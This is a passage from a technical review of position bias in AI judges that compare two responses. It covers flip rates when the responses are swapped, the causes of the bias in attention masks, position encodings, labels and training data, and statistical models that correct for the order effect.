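These studies differ partly because only Lukassen and colleagues subtracted the changes due to chance. Before any subtraction, their 2026 text judges flip on 4% to 15% of pairs, and the single judges in *FrontierFinance* flip on 11% to 21%. These ranges overlap, so the studies disagree much less than the headline figures of 6 in 100 and 21 in 100 suggest.

The strength of the bias also depends on how close the paired responses are in quality. In *FrontierFinance*, the panel's verdicts were fourteen times as likely to flip when its confidence was lowest as when it was highest. The typed decision models show a similar pattern. Across most of Lukassen and colleagues' bias tests, including the one for position, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. They also cite a test of Jev in which changing only the order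 flipped 46% of the verdicts below 0.6 and 3 of the 1,293 at 0.9 or above.

This means that a test set's mix of pairs can move a judge's flip rate a great deal. Take the rates for Sonnet 4.5 in the table above. If half of the pairs are close, a quarter clear and a quarter very clear, its overall rate is

0.5 × 27% + 0.25 × 12% + 0.25 × 2% = 17%

If instead 10% of the pairs are close, 30% clear and 60% very clear, the same judge's flip rate falls to 7.5%. A flip rate measured on one set of pairs therefore poorly predicts the rate on another, particularly when the second set compares two versions of the same model, whose answers tend to be similar.

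Shi and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the quality gap in 2025, and their study is still the best evidence on what else affects position bias. They used two benchmarks, one of chat questions and one of software development, with 22 tasks and answers from about 40 models. Position bias varied considerably between judges and between tasks, while the length of the answers and of the other parts of the prompt had only a weak influence. So an evaluator can't assume that a judge that passed a swap test on chat answers will pass one on code, but has less reason to worry about answer length in itself.

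The typed models give some support to both points, though the analysis pools all the bias tests, not just the one for position. The source of a pair affected whether a verdict flipped, but the relative length of the two answers had no detectable effect. Among the real user questions, verdicts flipped most often on pairs written by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, two closely related models. The odds of a flip were 60% lower when a piece of tested code was paired with code from an open model. Lukassen and colleagues don't explain this, but the quality gap is the obvious candidate.

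The newer text judges in their study are clearly better than GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o on the same pairs with the same prompt, so the models themselves have improved. But newer judges are not always better. GPT-5.4 mini is newer than Haiku 4.5, yet it chose the first response on 97% of its flipped pairs when Brocai and Becker had it compare school texts. The older open-weight judges that Awuni and colleagues tested flipped on 42% to 79% of pairs.

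Larger judges may also have less position bias. Kev and Tev1, with 4 billion parameters each, have excesses of 19 and 24 points, while Perplexity Decider and Clef, with 27 billion each, have excesses of 8 and 14. All four descend from the Qwen family. But the evidence is weak because there are only four models and their training differed. Qwen3.8-27B, which is as large as Perplexity Decider and Clef, still changed 15% of its verdicts after the swap.

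### Does reasoning before the verdict help?

The judging results are only weak evidence that reasoning caused the improvement, though a model that works through both answers has more opportunity to notice what is in them. All seven text judges, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, explained themselves before giving a verdict, so a short explanation doesn't prevent a strong position bias. The two judges with the lowest flip rates, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, also used hidden reasoning at a low setting before they replied, but Sonnet 5.5 did nearly as well with it switched off.

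The developers of Clef and Perplexity Decider both started from Qwen3.8-27B, so these two typed models can be compared more closely with it. They write no explanation and flipped on 14% and 8% of the pairs. Qwen wrote an explanation each time and still flipped on 15%. The sources of the flips differ, because Qwen changes many verdicts by chance and the typed models change almost none that way. Lukassen and colleagues say that their design cannot show whether the missing explanation, the fine-tuning or the form of the request causes the typed models' bias.

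Multiple-choice questions offer a cleaner test, because researchers can turn reasoning on and off in the same model. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, used MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions. They put the correct option first for every question, then second, third and fourth, and compared accuracy across the four runs. The spread is the highest accuracy minus the lowest, in percentage points, and would be near zero for a model that ignored the order.

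In the table, "direct" means the model only named an option, and "step by step" means the prompt asked it to reason first. The last column gives the largest spread among Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, also with step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Direct, English | Step by step, English | Step by step, worst other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 20.1 (Spanish) |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 12.8 (Chinese) |
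| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 | 27.5 (Japanese) |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 29.5 (Arabic) |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 7.0 (Spanish) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 12.4 (Japanese) |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 3.4 (Japanese) |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 (Chinese) |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the spread in six of the eight models, made no difference to GPT-5.2, and raised the spread of DeepSeek-V3.2. When the prompt also contained five worked examples, the effect varied widely between models. Reasoning lowered the spread of Qwen3-1.7B from 56.9 to 5.5 points but raised that of GPT-5.2 from 2.2 to 8.1.

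Li and colleagues also tested two DeepSeek models in thinking mode, in which a model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 became less sensitive to the position of the correct option. DeepSeek-V4 had little room to improve, and its accuracy fell slightly. Li and colleagues describe thinking models as "almost immune" to position bias, which is a strong conclusion to draw from two models by one developer.

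They also conclude that larger models have less position bias. The smallest model clearly fits this pattern, but the trend among the others is uneven. With direct answers, Qwen3-235B has nearly twice the spread of Qwen3-8B. The differences between languages, shown in the last column, are more useful to evaluators. GPT-5.2 had a spread of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, though it was asked to reason step by step in both. The tests in other languages used only about a tenth as many questions, so a spread of two or three points there could be noise, but 20 points is too large for that. A check in English is therefore little evidence of how biased a judge will be in Arabic or Japanese.

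Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investment portfolios, a task with no correct answer. Each portfolio was described by its expected return and risk, and the models had to answer with a single token, such as "A", which left no room for written reasoning. For models with open weights, they could also read the internal scores behind each choice. Moving a portfolio to another place in the list could change its score, but the model's ranking of the portfolios stayed fairly stable. As with the close pairs, its choices visibly shifted only when it rated two portfolios almost equally.

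Neither study involves judging two long answers. An exam question has one correct option and the options are short, so a model that works out the solution first can look for it in the list. A judge usually has no such solution to look for. Li and colleagues also kept the labels A to D in alphabetical order, so their test can't separate position bias from label bias. Finding out whether reasoning makes a judge less sensitive to order would require running the same judge on the same pairs with reasoning on and off, in both orders, and resending the prompts to measure how much the verdicts vary by chance, which none of these studies did.

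## Why would a model prefer an answer because of where it stands?

Researchers have proposed four causes of position bias: the direction in which a model reads its prompt, a preference for certain labels, patterns learned from unbalanced training data, and near-ties in which a small influence decides the winner. Several of these may affect the same verdict. In some experiments, researchers changed part of a model and saw the bias change, while in others they only observed a correlation.

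### Reading in one direction

A language model splits its prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the model use information from other tokens when processing each token. Most chat models restrict this with a causal mask, so the model can use only the token itself and those before it. In a judging prompt, the model can therefore use the first answer when processing the second, but not the second when processing the first. As a result, it processes the two answers differently even if their text is identical.

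Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, worked out how this asymmetry builds up over many layers. A tiny example shows the idea. Suppose a prompt has three tokens, one for the first answer, one for the second and one at the end, where the model gives its verdict. Each token attends equally to everything it can read. In the first layer, the verdict token takes a third of its content from each token. In the second layer it reads both answers again, but by now half of what the second answer's token holds came from the first answer. The first answer's share keeps growing:

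| Layers | From the first answer | From the second answer | From the verdict token itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

Wu and colleagues proved that in networks made only of such attention layers, the share of the first token approaches 100% as layers are added. They also trained small networks to look up the label of an item in a list of eight, with the right item equally likely to be in any position. Adding layers strengthened the networks' bias towards earlier items. Because the training data favoured no position, the bias must have come from the networks' design.

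This result can't be applied directly to a judge. The proof leaves out the way real models carry each token's own content forward from layer to layer, which slows the mixing. More importantly, a model that takes in more of the first answer may also take in more of its mistakes, so the theory predicts that the first answer will have more influence, but not that it will win more often.

### Distance and opening tokens

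Attention alone does not depend on how far apart two tokens are, so models add a position encoding. The most popular kind, rotary position encoding, rotates the numbers that represent a token by an angle that grows with its position. The attention between two tokens then depends on the distance between them and tends to weaken as it grows. Since the verdict comes at the end of the prompt, this favours the second answer, which is closer.

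The mask and the encoding therefore pull in opposite directions. Wu and colleagues calculated the balance for a simpler encoding that lowers the attention score by a fixed penalty m for each token of distance. In a network with t layers, the token with the most influence stands about

x* = t / (e^m − 1)

tokens back. With a penalty of 0.1, that is 95 tokens back for 10 layers and 190 for 20. If each answer is 100 tokens long and the verdict follows directly, the first network draws most on the second answer and the second network on the first. Rotary encoding behaves similarly, but its fading is much weaker.

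The theory allows a preference for either position, depending on depth, encoding and distance. It also implies that longer answers shift the preference, because they move the first answer further from the verdict. Shi and colleagues found that length only weakly influenced real judges, which suggests that the theory explains at most part of the preference.

Many models also give a lot of attention to the opening tokens of a prompt, known as attention sinks, whatever those tokens contain. Wu and colleagues trace these sinks to the same accumulation. Every later token can read the first token, and the function that turns scores into attention weights never gives a readable token a weight of exactly zero, so the first token keeps gaining influence. In a judging prompt, however, the opening tokens usually belong to the instructions, so a sink there doesn't directly favour either answer.

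Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, showed that order can affect the result of a standard transformer only through the attention mask and the position encoding. Every other part treats a token the same way wherever it stands. When they changed both parts so that neither answer came first in the computation, the order could no longer affect the verdict. This change may therefore be a remedy. Their proof doesn't explain why a judge favours one position over the other. Even a habit learned from training data would have to act through the mask or the encoding, since a model with neither couldn't tell which answer came first.

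### Judges that lean the other way

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested open models on RewardBench, once with the better answer always placed first and once with it always placed second.

| Judge | Accuracy, better answer first | Accuracy, better answer second | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5, 1.8B | 36.3% | 66.2% | −29.9 |
| Qwen 1.5, 4B | 29.5% | 76.6% | −47.1 |
| Qwen 1.5, 7B | 61.4% | 59.6% | +1.8 |
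| Qwen 1.5, 32B | 74.2% | 74.8% | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5, 72B | 79.6% | 69.5% | +10.1 |
| Qwen 1.5, 110B | 87.2% | 75.7% | +11.5 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 67.5% | 66.3% | +1.2 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 78.0% | 76.5% | +1.5 |

The two smallest Qwen models strongly favour the second answer and the two largest favour the first. Larger models usually have more layers, so this is roughly what the theory predicts. But the two Llama models have similarly small position biases, although one has 32 layers and the other 80. Models of different sizes also differ in many other ways, so the Qwen pattern is only a correlation.

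A more direct test was to remove the attention between the two answers and leave the position encoding in place. If the first answer benefits because the second answer's tokens attend to it, removing that attention should shift the judge's preference towards the second answer. The table gives the same difference as before, so a positive number means the judge does better when the better answer comes first.

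| Judge | Pairs | Normal attention | Attention between answers cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | all | +1.2 | −9.5 |
| Llama 3, 8B | reasoning | +14.3 | −23.0 |
| Qwen 1.5, 7B | all | +1.8 | +9.1 |
| Qwen 1.5, 7B | reasoning | +7.8 | +16.6 |

Llama's preference shifted towards the second answer, as expected, but Qwen's shifted further towards the first. The link between the answers clearly affects both judges' preferences, and it affects them in different directions. Neither model had learned to work without the link, and their accuracy on randomly ordered pairs fell by 3 to 4 points, so some of the shift may have happened because removing it made them worse judges.

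Position bias can also be strong without a causal mask. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, which supply the scores used to train other models. All but one favoured the first option over the last. The exception was built on DeBERTa, which reads in both directions, and it strongly favoured the last option. This is consistent with the idea that a causal mask makes models favour the beginning, but a single model that differs from the rest in many other ways is weak evidence.

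A causal mask does not guarantee a preference for early text. In *Position of Uncertainty*, Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues (2025) had two models answer questions in English, Russian, German, Hindi and Vietnamese, with the one relevant passage at the top, middle or bottom of the prompt. Qwen 2.5 7B did better with late passages, despite its causal mask. The favoured position depended mainly on the model, with some variation between languages. In *PRIMEAPE*, the preference for the first position also varied with the language and with the criterion, such as truthfulness or naturalness. A model's architecture is the same in every language, so it can explain variation between languages only indirectly, for instance because some languages need more tokens for the same text.

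The amount of attention a model gives an option is a poor guide to whether it will choose that option. In a test with 80 options, *Overwhelmed by Choice* found that Llama 3.1 8B spread its attention fairly evenly and Phi-4-mini gave more to later options, yet both mostly picked early ones. The paper also tested the effect of inserting the correct option at different points in the list. The later it appeared, the less often it replaced the wrong option that the model had preferred without it. An answer that a judge prefers early on might gain a similar advantage when the judge compares two long answers, but this experiment tested only long lists.

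### A preference for the letter B

Some of what looks like position bias is label bias. *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, a post for AI safety researchers, describes a simple way to tell the two apart. In its experiment, Llama 2 7B classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative as the layout of the two options changed step by step.

| Options, in the order shown | Option the model tended to choose | Explanation this rules out |
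|---|---|---|
| (A) Negative, (B) Positive | (B) Positive | |
| (A) Positive, (B) Negative | (B) Negative | a preference for the word "positive" |
| (B) first, (A) second | (B), whichever word it stood for | a preference for the last option |

After the second step, the model seemed to favour the last option, but the third step, which put B first, showed that it favoured the letter. Replacing the letters with P for positive and N for negative raised accuracy on negative reviews from 15% to 96% and lowered it on positive reviews from 100% to 75%. The new labels clearly changed the bias, but they may also have made the task easier, because P and N are the initials of the right words.

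In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test to separate the effect of an option's label from that of its position. They used 20 models and exam questions with two to five options. For each letter, they calculated how often a model was right when that letter was the correct answer. They measured bias as the standard deviation of these rates, which is zero if the model does equally well on every letter.

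Zheng, Zhou and colleagues then shuffled the letters, so that the first option might be called C, to measure label bias separately from position bias. In a second variation, they removed the letters, which left only position bias. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the measured bias was 5.5 with the usual letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with none. Most of the bias therefore came from the letters, and the researchers concluded that labels are a primary cause of bias across the models they tested.

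Removing the letters also changes how a model has to answer, which makes the comparison less clean. GPT-3.5 Turbo had to write out the option it chose, while for the open models the probabilities of each option's full text were compared. Some position bias remained, marginal for GPT-3.5 Turbo but pronounced for the first-generation Llama 30B and for Falcon 40B. Claude-v1 and GPT-4 differed in the same way when the assistants were renamed in the MT-Bench study.

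Labels and positions may affect a model through separate parts. *UniBias* (2024) examined Llama 2 7B and found that its feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own, favoured the label "A" before the model was given any question. An attention head (one of the units that carry out attention in parallel within a layer) favoured whichever option came first. Option A usually comes first, so the two preferences add up. The film-review test found a preference for B in the chat version of the same model, another sign that these preferences depend on the version and the prompt.

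### Habits from training data

A model learns to predict text, so if exam answer keys contain more Bs than other letters, guessing B improves its predictions. A former exam tutor suggested this explanation in a comment on the Llama 2 post, and recalled a state test from 2002 on which 38% of the correct answers were B. That is an anecdote, but human preference labels can be unbalanced too. On every criterion except safety, *PRIMEAPE*'s annotators chose the answer labelled A in 58% to 64% of the judgments that had a winner. *PRIMEAPE* is a test set, but a judge trained on similar labels could make fewer errors by choosing A when unsure.

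The clearest evidence that data can create a preference comes from a second experiment by Wu and colleagues with small networks. In the training lists, the right item was first half the time and last the other half. Networks with a position encoding learned to favour both ends, while those with only a causal mask learned to favour just the beginning. The architecture therefore limits which preferences a model can learn from its data. The networks with encodings were also weakest in the middle of the list, a pattern also seen in large models, but they didn't show this weakness with the other training data the researchers tried.

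For real models the evidence is less direct. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues put the correct option in each of the four places on MMLU questions. Falcon 40B was most accurate when the correct option was third (64.8%). The version tuned to follow instructions was most accurate when it was fourth (69.1%) and least accurate when it was first (38.3%). The two models share an architecture and their original training, so the later tuning must have changed the preference. The correct option's letter changed whenever its place did, so the tuning could have changed a preference for letters or for places.

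*Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper produced largely by an automated research system, compared two versions of Llama 2 7B adapted for long prompts. One had a moderate position bias, and the other strongly favoured the end of the prompt. The models differed both in how their developers had stretched the position encoding and in whether they had received instruction tuning, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered.

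Training data can't be the whole explanation either. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues found no consistent preference among Llama models of different sizes trained on the same data. They suspect that the contents and order of the data interact with model size and training settings. This would explain why preferences vary and would make a new model's preference hard to predict, but it is a guess.

### Why close calls tip

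A simple mathematical model shows why position bias is strongest on close pairs. Let d be how much better a judge rates answer X than answer Y, and let k be a constant advantage for whichever answer comes first. When X is shown first, it wins if d + k is above zero. When X is shown second, it wins if d − k is above zero. The order therefore decides the winner whenever d is between −k and k.

Suppose the judge's lean, k, is fixed at 0.5. If quality gaps are spread evenly between −5 and 5, the order decides 10% of pairs. If they are spread evenly between −1 and 1, it decides 50%. How close the answers are in quality therefore explains when the order matters, but not why the judge leans towards one position or which position that is.

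*The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports an extreme case of this in three small Qwen3 judges. The prompt asked for a single character as the verdict, but on many pairs the judge's most likely first token was something else, such as the start of an explanation. The researchers read the verdict in two ways. They took whichever of the two verdict labels was more probable as the first token, and they also let the judge write its response and took the conclusion.

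On the 924 pairs where the judge would not have opened with a verdict in both orders, its forced early verdict flipped 89.7% of the time when the answers were swapped, and 827 of those 829 flips favoured the first answer. When the judge was free to write, 47.5% of the pairs flipped, close to the 50% that coin tosses would produce. Its accuracy on these pairs was near chance either way, so it could barely distinguish the better answer from the worse, and a verdict forced early mostly went to whichever answer came first. The labels don't explain this preference, because it appeared whether the answers were labelled X and Y, A and B, or 1 and 2.

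This experiment is also better evidence that writing helps than the comparisons between different judges are, because it kept the model and the pairs the same. It covers only judges with up to 8 billion parameters, mostly on difficult technical questions. A similar effect could contribute to the bias of typed decision models, but the experiment didn't include any.

### Switching off parts of a judge

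Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, provide the strongest evidence on which internal components produce position bias in real judges. They changed the internal activity of 41 open models during judging and checked whether the verdicts changed. Switching off the attention heads most involved in position bias reduced it by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for heads chosen at random. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias on other benchmarks by 51%. A small set of heads therefore accounts for a large part of the bias, even on prompts that weren't used to find them.

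Mukherjee and Sitaram found that length bias had its own source within each judge, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to answer length. Removing this direction changed their measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, slightly past zero. Correcting either position bias or length bias therefore doesn't necessarily correct the other.

Their results also show that evidence from observation alone can mislead. A common shortcut estimates how much each part of a model contributes directly to the output, without switching anything off. Its ranking of the parts correlated only weakly (0.31) with the ranking by actual effect, because 82% of the biased effect passed through other parts of the model first. Removing a head whose output favours the first answer therefore may not change the verdict.

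Other researchers have looked for a general record of position inside the model. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) identified internal values that rise or fall steadily from the start of a prompt to the end, and proposed rescaling one of them to reduce the bias. In *One Bias After Another*, removing information about position from reward models reduced their bias in many cases. The size of the reduction varied between models, and some bias always remained.

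These interventions show that particular parts of a judge help produce its position bias. But switching those parts off can't show whether they came to favour one position during training because of the causal mask, the data or an interaction between the two.

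## What does a random order do to an average result?

Random placement stops either model from gaining by its position on average, but it also makes the better model's lead look smaller than it is. Suppose a judge picks the first answer regardless of quality on 30% of pairs, about what GPT-4 did with near-identical answers in 2023, and picks the better answer on the rest. It compares models X and Y, and X has the better answer to 70% of the questions. If the order is as likely to decide one question as another, X's win rate depends on where its answers appear:

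| X's answers come | Calculation | X's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| always first | 30% + 70% × 70% | 79% |
| always second | 70% × 70% | 49% |
| first or second at random | average of the two | 64% |

With a fixed order, an evaluator could report that X is far ahead or slightly behind. Random placement removes this favouritism. But X deserves to lead by 40 points (70 to 30) and leads by only 28 (64 to 36). The order decides 30% of the pairs, and random placement splits those evenly between the models, so only the other 70% contribute to the lead. If w is the win rate a model deserves and f the share of pairs that the order decides, then

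measured win rate = 1/2 + (1 − f)(w − 1/2)

With random ordering, the better model stays ahead unless the order decides every pair. However, two win rates are comparable only if the order decides the same share of pairs in both. A model that deserves a 64% win rate would get 64% from an unbiased judge but less from a biased one, so its lead can grow just because the evaluator has switched to a less biased judge.

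Pairs on which the judge always picks the second response also count towards f. Suppose a judge always picks the first response on 15% of pairs, always picks the second on another 15%, and picks the better response on the rest. X scores 64% with this judge in any order, so random placement does not change its score.

The first-place share therefore gives only a minimum for f, equal to twice the share's distance from 50%. For Qwen 3 8B, that distance was 19 points, so the order must have decided at least 38% of pairs (ties aside), which would cut the lead in the example by at least 38%. The smallest distance that Norman and colleagues found was 0.2 points, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This suggests little overall favouritism towards either position, but f could still be large.

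### The luck of the draw

On a test of 80 questions, a random draw rarely puts X first exactly 40 times. The number of times X comes first has a standard deviation of √80/2, or about 4.5 questions, which is 5.6% of the test. Coming first instead of second raises X's win rate by 30 points on average, so the variation in order alone gives that win rate a standard deviation of 0.3 × 5.6, or about 1.7 points. An evaluator can remove this part of the error by putting each model first on exactly half the questions.

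It also matters which questions X comes first on. If the order decides 24 particular questions (30% of 80), X's results on them are like 24 coin tosses. The total standard deviation is then 3.1 points, and putting each model first on 40 questions lowers it only to 2.6.

These errors shrink as the test grows, from 3.1 points to 0.3 with 8,000 questions. The six-point gap between 64% and 70% does not shrink. Zheng and colleagues set a large scale as the condition for random placement, but scale removes only the random part of the error. Judging every pair in both orders would remove the variation caused by random ordering, but X's average would still be 64%.

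### A model from taste tests and sport

Real judges change their verdicts with the order mostly when the two responses are close in quality, but the example assumes that the order decides close and lopsided pairs equally often. Statisticians modeled this effect long before language-model judges existed.

In its original form of 1952, the Bradley–Terry model puts the probability that object i beats object j at π_i / (π_i + π_j), where π is an object's strength. In taste tests, though, a sample may win because the taster tries it first, and sports teams win more often at home. R. R. Davidson and R. J. Beaver proposed a single correction for such effects in 1977. As Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe it, a number γ multiplies the strength of whichever object comes first:

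probability that i wins when it comes first = γπ_i / (γπ_i + π_j)

If γ is 1, the order has no effect. If γ is 3, the first of two equal objects wins three times in four. To fit the model, a statistician chooses the strengths and γ so that the expected number of wins matches the actual number, both for each object and for first place.

Two years earlier, Beaver and D. V. Gokhale had modeled the order effect by addition. In their model, described in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Paired comparison model*, each pair has its own bonus δ, and the first object wins with probability (π_i + δ) / (π_i + π_j). Unless δ is limited, this probability can exceed 100%. For example, strengths of 0.9 and 0.1 with a bonus of 0.2 give 110%. Multiplying by γ avoids this problem and uses the same γ for all pairs.

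The multiplication becomes an addition on the scale of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of winning. A log-odds of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance, 1 to 73%, 2 to 88% and 3 to 95%. Let d = ln(π_i/π_j) be the quality gap as the judge rates it, and b = ln γ the order effect. The log-odds that an answer wins are then

d + b when it comes first, and d − b when it comes second

A negative b means the judge favours the answer shown second. The table shows how an answer with a quality gap of 1 fares as the order effect grows.

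| Order effect b | Wins when first | Wins when second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% |
| 2 | 95% | 27% | 61% |
| 3 | 98% | 12% | 55% |
| 4 | 99% | 5% | 52% |

The average falls because no win rate can exceed 100%. At b = 2, an answer that would win 73% of the time without position bias gains only 22 points when it comes first but loses 46 when it comes second.

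### Why the better answer stays ahead by less

The pattern in the table holds for every quality gap and every order effect. The proof is shortest in terms of leads, meaning the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. Let u be the lead that the better answer would have without any order effect, and t the lead of first place over second when the answers are equally good. In this model u = tanh(d/2) and t = tanh(b/2), where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, rises from −1 to 1. The addition rule for tanh gives the better answer's lead in each order:

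when it comes first: (u + t) / (1 + ut)

when it comes second: (u − t) / (1 − ut)

The average of the two simplifies to

average lead = u × (1 − t²) / (1 − u²t²)

For the better answer, u lies between 0 and 1, and so does t² if b is finite and not zero. The fraction is therefore positive, so the average lead is positive and the better answer wins more than half the time. Because u²t² is smaller than t², the fraction is also below 1, which makes the lead smaller than it should be. With d = 1 and b = 2, u is 0.46 and the fraction is 0.48. The average lead is then 0.22, which corresponds to a win rate of 61%. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for language-model judges.

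Random placement preserves a smaller fraction of a small lead than of a large one. At b = 2, the average result shows only 42% of the true lead when two answers are nearly equal, but 91% when one answer should win 98% of the time. Small improvements are therefore harder to see, which is a problem for an evaluator comparing two versions of the same model.

For nearly equal answers, the fraction reduces to 1 − t². Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, tested this prediction on judges' verdicts on 990 questions. They used 594 to estimate each judge's order effect and another 198 to measure how strongly the verdicts responded to quality, once ignoring the order and once allowing for it. Ignoring the order made most judges look less responsive; Llama-4-Scout's figure, for example, fell from 0.67 to 0.36.

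Liu and colleagues could calculate the ratio of the two figures for 15 judges, and on average it was within about 3% of the prediction. This is good evidence that the shrinkage affects real judges, but weaker evidence that the model describes them well, because both measurements assume the same logistic curve.

A ranking can put the right answers on top even when the judge has a large order effect. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, built sets of 30 answers to factual questions from true and false statements, with exactly five fully correct answers in each set. Fifteen judges compared every pair in both orders. The estimated order effect was 1.42 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.36 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.95 for GPT-5.1, so between equal answers these judges would pick the first about 81%, 80% and 72% of the time. Yet the five answers these three judges ranked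 highest were always the five correct ones, even without correction for order. Each of the three judged at most three sets, so this is more an illustration than a measurement.

### When the order effect varies

If b is the same in every comparison, the average win rate always rises with the quality gap, so models that face the same opponents end up in the right order. If b varies, they may not. Suppose an evaluator compares two models, X and Z, with the same baseline:

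| Model | Quality gap d to the baseline | Order effect b | Win rate without the order effect | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| Z | 1.2 | 3 | 77% | 56% |

Both models correctly rank above the baseline, but Z ranks well below X even though Z is better. Randomizing the order of the responses or adding more questions would not correct this.

A difference that large is possible if the evaluator tests the two models on different tasks. Three judges appear in both Xu and colleagues' tests and *BayesJudge*'s summary comparisons. *BayesJudge* reports its estimates on a scale where the same number means twice the effect, so the table doubles them.

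| Judge | Order effect on summaries | Order effect on factual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.7 | +0.05 |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.1 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.2 | −0.08 |

The order effects of GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are similar on both tasks. Haiku's is very large on summaries and almost zero on factual answers. Changing the judge or the prompt from one model to the next could have the same effect as changing the task.

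A leaderboard is safer when all models answer the same questions and have the same judge. The order effect could then cause a wrong ranking only if it depended on which models were being compared, for instance because the judge finds some styles of answer harder to tell apart. Cai and colleagues simulated a milder version of this problem, in which b varied at random between pairs of models, regardless of their quality. They ranked ten models from 20,000 simulated verdicts and 800 human comparisons, using a method that assumes a constant b for each judge. As the standard deviation of b rose from 0 to 1, the rank correlation with the true order (Kendall's tau) fell from 0.97 to 0.93. Moderate variation of this kind therefore does little harm, though variation that consistently works against one model would do more.

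### Estimating the order effect

Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities removes a constant order effect completely, because the average of d + b and d − b is d. In the example with d = 1 and b = 2, the two win rates of 95% and 27% have log-odds of 3 and −1. Their average is 1, which converts to the correct win rate of 73%. A single verdict has no finite log-odds, since the answer either won or lost, so the evaluator has to collect many verdicts and fit a model that includes b. DIAL, the method Cai and colleagues propose, fits such a model with a separate b for each judge.

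Graded verdicts can similarly be used to separate position bias from quality on a single pair. In *The Format is the Filter* (2026), the judges' verdicts run from +2 (the first answer is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). If each verdict is the sum of a quality difference and a constant bonus for first place, the bonus is half the sum of the verdicts in the two orders, and the quality difference is half the difference between them. By this method, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model each favoured second place by a third of a step, on average over 500 comparisons.

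The separation fails near the ends of the scale, for the same reason that win rates shrink. Coming first can't raise the score of an answer that deserves +2, but coming second can still lower it.

Cai and colleagues prove that results averaged over both orders generally don't fit an ordinary Bradley–Terry model without b. In such a model, log-odds add up along a chain, so if X has log-odds of 1 against Y, and Y has log-odds of 1 against Z, then X must have log-odds of 2 against Z. With b = 2, averaging turns the log-odds of 1 into 0.45 and the log-odds of 2 into 1.05. Twice 0.45 is 0.90, not 1.05, so no set of strengths can reproduce all three results.

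The error may still be small. In this example, adding the two shorter steps predicts that X beats Z 71% of the time, but the averaged figure is 74%. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the best fit may come close.

Including b matters more when an evaluator combines several judges and gives more weight to those that respond strongly to quality. Without b, a judge with a large order effect looks insensitive to quality and gets less weight, even if it can tell good answers from bad. Liu and colleagues found that including b changed the three lowest-ranked judges in three of four data sets. On MT-Bench, the benchmark of Zheng and colleagues, it moved GPT-4 ahead of Claude-v1 to first place, matching a ranking from 1,689 human votes.

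Including b reduced the error in predicting new verdicts by 14% to 23% for the judges, but by only about 1.5% for human votes. Error was measured by log loss, which penalises confident mistakes.

### When one order is enough to find b

An evaluator who uses random placement can estimate b without extra calls, just by recording which answer came first. Each pair of answers appears in only one order, but over many questions each pair of models appears in both. In the opening example, X won 79% of the time when it came first and 49% when it came second, and this 30-point difference equals the share of pairs that the order decided.

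Sometimes b can be estimated even if no two models were compared in both orders. For example, if X was shown first against both Y and Z, and Y was shown first against Z, we can add the log-odds of X against Y, Y against Z, and Z against X. The quality gaps cancel because each model's quality is added once and subtracted once. The first two comparisons each contribute +b and the third contributes −b, because Z was shown second, so the sum is b.

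Cai and colleagues show a general rule for when b can be estimated, provided that the comparisons connect all the models. An evaluator can follow a chain of comparisons from one model back to itself, counting +1 for each step whose starting model came first and −1 for each step whose starting model came second. If at least one such chain has a nonzero total, b can be estimated. Three models that have all been compared with each other always satisfy the rule, because three steps of +1 or −1 can't add up to zero.

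The rule fails when every comparison is between a new model and an old one and the new model always comes first, a design that an evaluator might easily choose. Any chain that returns to its start alternates between new and old models, so its steps cancel. If the new models win 70% of the time, they may be better, or all the models may be equally good and the judge may favour whichever response comes first. Both explanations predict the same verdicts, however many questions the evaluator adds. Swapping the order in even a few pairs would distinguish them.

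### A test with 5% of the pairs swapped

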